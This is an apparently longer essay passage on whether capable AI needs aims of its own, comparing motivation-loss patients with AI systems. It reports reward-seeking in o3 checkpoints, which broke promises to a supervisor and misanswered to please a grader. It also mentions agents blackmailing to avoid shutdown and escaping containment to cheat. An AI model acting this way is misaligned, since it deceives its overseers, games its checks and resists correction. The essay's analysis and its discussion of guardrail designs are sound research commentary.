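Here *f* is a feature of the code, such as a compact way of writing a loop. If the first copy used the compact loop in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points toward the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developers' preference would have a negative gap. The comparison needs two copies because reading about compact loops might make any model use more of them. Both copies read about them, so this effect should largely cancel out.

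The average gap across 14 coding tests tended to rise during o3's training. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. So the model was becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish the work without that tool.

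| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version did, so it was not simply more dishonest. Its honesty had come to depend on what it believed would earn a high score. The documents about honesty probably made every version somewhat more likely to keep its promises, so the difference between the rates under the two beliefs is more informative than either rate alone.

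To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models whose leanings they knew. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests had a gap of 86. The summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* adds that a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, moved much less. In another example from the summary, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. The prompt contained a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

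If these results are right, the late versions of o3 had a standing aim that did not come from the person asking, and the patients seem to have no such aim. That would make these versions of o3 more like the oracle that pursues accuracy than like Smigrodzki's machine without motives. The researchers leave open whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also treat the tendency as specific to a type of situation, so a model might reason about graders in a coding task but not in ordinary conversation.

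These were unfinished versions without safety training, not the public o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking. The amount or variety of the training may make the difference.

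### Why a trait can spread in training

Researchers have begun to work out mathematically when training would make a trait like this more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the pressures that change how often a trait appears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

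change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which selection multiplies each member of the population, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. If one round of training multiplies the frequency of those answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, so the share rises from 20 to 24 percent. If reasoning about the grader kept the same relative advantage, it would appear in about 72 percent of answers after ten rounds.

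The equation depends only on a correlation, so a trait can spread without contributing to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this with a very small artificial learner. The reward depended only on the quality of the learner's actions, and the researchers made a second trait correlate with quality. Training made that trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, though the trait had no effect on the reward. Training could not produce the trait if none of the possible actions had it.

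Seeking reward may have a further advantage over narrower habits, because it works in every setting. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 rounds, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each kind has its own trick for scoring well. Training strengthens each trick in only 100 rounds, but it could use all 10,000 to strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards. In another mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that reasoning about reward can dominate after training, even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

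But doing what the user intended is also a general strategy, and it would also score well on any task with a good grader. Seeking reward scores higher only where the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that reward-seeking motives will arise. It suggests that inoculation prompting could help models with well-meaning motives score almost as highly. Developers using this technique tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit a flawed grader, so a model that does so is still following instructions.

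These results fit the training reading's claim about having ends better than the language models of 2020 did, but they do not support Yudkowsky's reason for expecting drive to appear, which was that a system without it would think less well. A trait that spreads by correlation need not help the system think, and a preference for satisfying the grader can make it worse at the job, as it did for the user who wanted an odd number. None of these experiments tested whether a model that seeks reward also starts anything without a cue, and the late versions of o3 broke promises only after somebody had given them a task.

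## 2025 to 2026: the renewed case for AI without aims of its own

The reward-seeking versions of o3 suggest that training can give a model an aim nobody intended. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, thinks developers can avoid this. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that people expect capable AI to have aims because every intelligence they know came from biological evolution.

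An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so every ability that evolution produced had to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers keep the network settings that reduce errors on training tasks, and the designs and data that produce useful systems, but none of this rewards a system for surviving. Drexler compares this selection to breeding cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to look after them. He also says that training a program to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He concludes that the default for AI is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role.

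An earlier version of Drexler's argument relied more on specialisation. He presented it in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and a 2019 report on what he called Comprehensive AI Services. In that model, as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises it, superintelligence could come from many narrow systems, each with its own task, instead of one general agent. Language models have since combined many tasks in one network. Drexler later proposed "open agencies", in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out work. In the 2025 version, some models draft plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and further models do the work with limited authority and resources. His proposal no longer requires narrow models, and he says a more intelligent model is better in every role.

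In a footnote, Drexler writes that intelligence and goals "were never separable" in evolved organisms. That may be true of how they evolved, but injury can separate them in an adult. The police officer could still hold a conversation, yet he went more than a day without asking for food. His case helps Drexler's argument by showing that even a brain shaped by selection for survival can keep much of its ability when the drive to survive has faded. But Drexler's main claim is about what training produces, and the patients' cases can't support that.

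Drexler accepts that AI can acquire goals through reinforcement learning, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal, or commercial pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks developers and governments can prevent it, because it depends on particular choices. This makes his thesis hard to refute, since he could attribute any AI's goals to one of these causes. It also allows Yudkowsky's forecast to come true for a different reason, because passive AI could disappear if customers keep paying for systems with more initiative, even though intelligence never required it.

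A reader forwarded the essay to a mailing list of the extropians, the community where Smigrodzki had made his prediction. There, John Clark replied to Drexler that AI systems had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. He thought this was to be expected because an intelligent system knows it can't achieve anything while it is off. The patients give some reason to doubt that such knowledge is enough to make a system act. The police officer presumably still knew that people need to eat, but he did nothing about it. The professor, who had no appetite but ate on principle, supports Clark's view better.

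Clark also argued that an AI without at least temporary goals couldn't do anything. But something that depends on cues can still have temporary goals, as the businessman's bridge games show.

### How Scientist AI would work

Drexler describes what he thinks AI is like by default, whereas Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a system that lacks aims by design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this system Scientist AI. They divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear.

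Bengio and colleagues' example of a mind without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. People with auto-activation deficit are close to an equivalent example of a mind without goal-directedness. The young Corsican woman could walk and understood requests, but she stayed in the sun until it burned her. The fit is imperfect because Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another. In the grip experiment, patients' skin responded to money, so they may have had preferences that no longer moved them to act, whereas Scientist AI would have no preferences to reconnect to action.

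It would work as follows.

1. A world model generates competing theories about what caused the observations in its data, in the form of statements that people can read.
2. It gives each theory a weight, which depends on how simple the theory is and how well it predicts the data.
3. Somebody asks how likely a statement is to be true.
4. A neural network called the inference machine estimates the theories' average answer, taking their weights into account.
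5. The system keeps no memory of the exchange, so the same question would get the same answer again.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a software patch will crash its records system. Under Theory A, the patch affects one program, while under Theory B it also changes a file that other programs use. Each extra bit (binary digit) in a theory's description halves the theory's starting weight.

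| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 20 bits | 22 bits |
| Relative starting weight | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of the test results, if the theory is true | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Starting weight × probability | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Final share of the weight | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a crash, if the theory is true | 2% | 60% |

The system would put the chance of a crash at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 31 percent. If the hospital accepted risks of up to 5 percent, it would reject the patch. An ordinary network might settle on Theory A, which explains the results equally well once one allows for its simplicity, and approve the patch. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI this way, as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks those whose risk is too high.

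Scientist AI would do less on request than either the patients or a chat model. Patients squeezed a grip as hard as the experimenters told them to, and the travelling salesman got dressed when hospital staff encouraged him. "Get dressed" is neither true nor false, so Scientist AI could only estimate something about the order, such as the chance that a particular person would obey it.

It would also depend heavily on coming up with rules that explain the world, and some of the patients were bad at coming up with rules. The professor never found the first card-sorting rule, and LD could sort cards by a rule he was given but could name few rules himself. The patients therefore offer some support for the part of the design that answers questions and very little for the part that forms theories. Language models are better evidence for the theory-forming part, because they produce possibilities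 readily.

Producing the right theories is harder. Bengio and colleagues compare it to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, which shows the height only where the searcher stands. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find a better one. In the hospital example, a system that never generated Theory B would estimate the risk at 2 percent and approve the patch.

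### Choosing experiments without payoffs

Yudkowsky's first objection in 2005 was that a mind needs utilities to decide what information is worth having. Bengio and colleagues answer this, at least for science, by proposing a system that would favour experiments expected to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is true. People would carry out the experiments.

This measure doesn't require payoffs. The gamble used earlier to explain Yudkowsky's objection had two equally likely outcomes, which is one bit of uncertainty, and a test predicted the outcome correctly 80 percent of the time. The test removes 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits on average, whether the gamble pays 10 or 1, although the test was worth 3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

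A system without preferences could identify the most informative experiment for a question, but it couldn't tell whether the question mattered. A laboratory could make that judgement by choosing the question. This would satisfy Yudkowsky's demand for utilities without giving the machine any of its own, provided people can keep up with the number of choices.

### Where the work stands

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the Predictor, the component that gives the probabilities.

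The paper develops an idea from the 2025 proposal about how the system should learn from text. A language model learns to continue what people wrote, so it can imitate their aims. The Predictor would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim. If someone claims on a website that a drug is harmless, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote that. The drug may be harmless, or the writer may be selling it. People could then ask whether the drug is harmless and get an answer that differs from what a typical writer would say.

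The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours a Predictor because of what happens after people read its answers. The counterfactual oracle's training is similar, since its trainers score only answers that nobody sees. Trainers could add the later events to the data for a new training run, but only as further facts to explain.

The central result is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

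probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The researchers group the possible Predictors by their distance from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those values are only an illustration, and the safety case depends on how small the real ones are. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider would require many wrong answers that fit together, which is unlikely by chance. They expect *C* to be small because training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. But it could favour them by accident if being dangerous happens to correlate with something that reduces error. The Price equation describes the same problem,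 in which a trait spreads because it correlates with success. They suggest checking whether information available to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, can identify stand-ins for dangerous Predictors among those with similar error.

They have not provided a finished method for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems that use the Predictor. LawZero is now researching such systems. *AI Safety* (2026) also describes the Predictor as a guardrail and recommends combining it with independent checks.

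Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that passive AI would lose to agents by suggesting that separate code, which people can inspect, could do the searching and acting. The whole system could then start on a timer and pursue a goal, even though the part that judges what is true would have no goal. This would be a deliberate example of what Yudkowsky called "an architecture capable of athymhormia". His prediction that such a design would be at a cognitive disadvantage remains untested, because a test would require a working Scientist AI good enough to compare with the best agents.

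The separation is also easy to undo. The 2025 paper warns that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out each answer, and report back what happened. A safe design would therefore not refute the selection reading of "must", which says that people build agents because they want them.

### The case that ability brings wanting

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would act as though it had desires, that these would conflict with human needs, and that it would be able to wipe people out. As in Soares's 2023 argument, this is a claim about behaviour. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but an observer can predict its moves better by expecting it to protect the queen. On this view, a system that succeeds at hard tasks has to keep choosing whatever leads to success,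 and people call that behaviour wanting.

A common objection is that a person can plan something without wanting it to happen. In the discussion of Soares's earlier essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a critic said he could devise plans to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares replied that the planner still wants something, such as to answer the question well, and that Soares claims only that a system can't do hard tasks without wanting anything at all.

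Soares also agrees that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold is designed to produce them. He doesn't regard this as evidence against his view, because the models of 2023 were still poor at long tasks.

Smigrodzki used the patients against the idea that intelligence brings drive, but they did well on short tasks and poorly on anything that required them to persist alone. They wanted little, in Soares's sense of the word, and achieved little over long periods, which is consistent with his argument. This doesn't show that wanting is necessary for long tasks, since one injury could have impaired both desire and persistence. The agents of 2026 challenge his argument more seriously, because they finish long projects with aims that mostly come from users.

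In *Computers Don't Want*, Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects the book's way of describing machines. Fortnow, a computer scientist who studies which problems computers can solve efficiently, thinks of any computer as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical device that follows instructions. Rice's theorem means, roughly, that no general method can work out from a program's code how it will behave. Fortnow argues that people mistake this difficulty for evidence of desires. He attributes any appearance of goals in an AI to its training, and writes that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

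Several readers asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different. KD's case makes their question more reasonable, because he found a job only after ropinirole had restored some of his drive. Doctors can explain much of this mechanically, but nobody would conclude that KD didn't want the job, so a mechanical explanation of behaviour doesn't rule out wanting.

His case also supports part of what Fortnow says. Doctors could tell that KD had lost his drive but kept his intelligence because they looked at what had changed in his brain and behaviour instead of assuming that an intelligent man must be motivated. Researchers can look for similar differences in AI systems, as they did in the experiments that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader. Those experiments are better evidence about a model's aims than its complexity or the fact that it runs on a computer.

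### Learning by acting

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, defends the importance of agency on different grounds. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, call agency a "core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent. They describe it as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has a low level of agency by this description, as does a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle.

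They argue that agency and intelligence developed together. Acting on an expectation also tests it, because the result may be a surprise. An animal that learns from the surprise can solve harder problems, which lets it act in more situations and learn more. They cite AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers say it improved as they removed human input.

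This idea of a profile describes the patients better than a simple division into agents and non-agents. LD could represent the world and learn a list of words, but at first he did very little without outside control. The patients' history also fits the claim about development, since they developed their abilities while they were active and lost their drive only later.

Chai and Railton themselves mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which people don't usually consider an agent. It shows that a system can learn to do valuable scientific work without acting in the world. Chai and Railton's argument is stronger for problems where the right data doesn't exist until somebody acts. Bengio and colleagues would leave the acting to people or separate code, because training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to avoid. The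 disagreement is about how much a system loses when something else does its experimenting, and nobody has yet measured this loss for a system like Scientist AI.

Chai and Railton also say that most current agents get their ends from people and choose only the subgoals and plans. They think flexible agents may eventually need to revise their ends too, as people do. The AlphaZero example doesn't support this claim, because AlphaZero always played to win.

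### What dependence on cues would mean for safety

No study has tested whether the patients would obey a harmful order or warn someone of danger. Any lesson about the safety of a capable AI that resembled them is therefore an inference from how they behaved in other situations.

The main benefit of such an AI would be that it had no projects of its own. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. It is hard to imagine the professor, who didn't even start conversations, doing anything comparable.

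But a mind that acts only when prompted serves whoever prompts it. Smigrodzki thought a machine without drive would be unlikely to turn on its owners. Its owners could still use it to harm other people. Chai and Railton raise a similar concern about AI that is fully under its users' control, since some users are malicious. Fortnow, who disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on most points, also worries more about how people will use AI than about AI turning hostile.

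However, a mind that acts only on cues could still refuse a request, because refusing is a response. The professor ate on principle, which suggests that principles can survive a loss of drive, and a patient might well reject a cruel request. The case reports don't settle this, because their requests were harmless, such as to get dressed or squeeze a grip. A system with no ends at all would need somebody else to supply its grounds for refusing. In Scientist AI, people would do this by choosing which harms the guardrail checks for and how much risk it allows, and whoever controlled those settings could weaken them.

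Chai and Railton think safety requires some independent judgement. They point out that at about three or four, children begin to resist adults' requests that seem harmful or unfair, and that a child who obeyed every adult would not be safe. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because evolution gave children social instincts that AI has not inherited. An AI with independent judgement might refuse a criminal's request, but it might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down.

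A mind that depends on cues may also fail to volunteer a warning. The young Corsican woman did not move to protect herself from the sun, and the police officer showed no concern for his relatives. Some patients would probably notice a danger to another person and say nothing unless asked, although a cry for help might be enough to rouse them.

Whether an AI model gives a needed warning can depend on whether anyone has asked it a question. Suppose a doctor asks a model for the usual dose of a drug, and the patient's notes show an allergy to it. Developers can train the model to mention the allergy, because the warning is part of a reply. But if the laboratory adds the allergy to the notes that night, after the doctor has prescribed the drug, the model will give no warning unless something prompts it. The hospital could run it whenever the notes change, using an automatic cue in place of the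 missing initiative. Scientist AI's guardrail does something similar by checking every answer for possible harm before releasing it. Such checks work only for the occasions and harms that somebody thought to include.

Drexler instead expects competition to favour AI that pleases people, and fears that such AI could damage their judgement, as social media has done, even without hidden aims. The patients did not try to please people. The professor gave short, accurate answers and seemed not to care what anyone thought of them. A chatbot that acts only when prompted but has learned to seek approval could be worse at giving warnings than he was, because it might leave out bad news even when asked for it.
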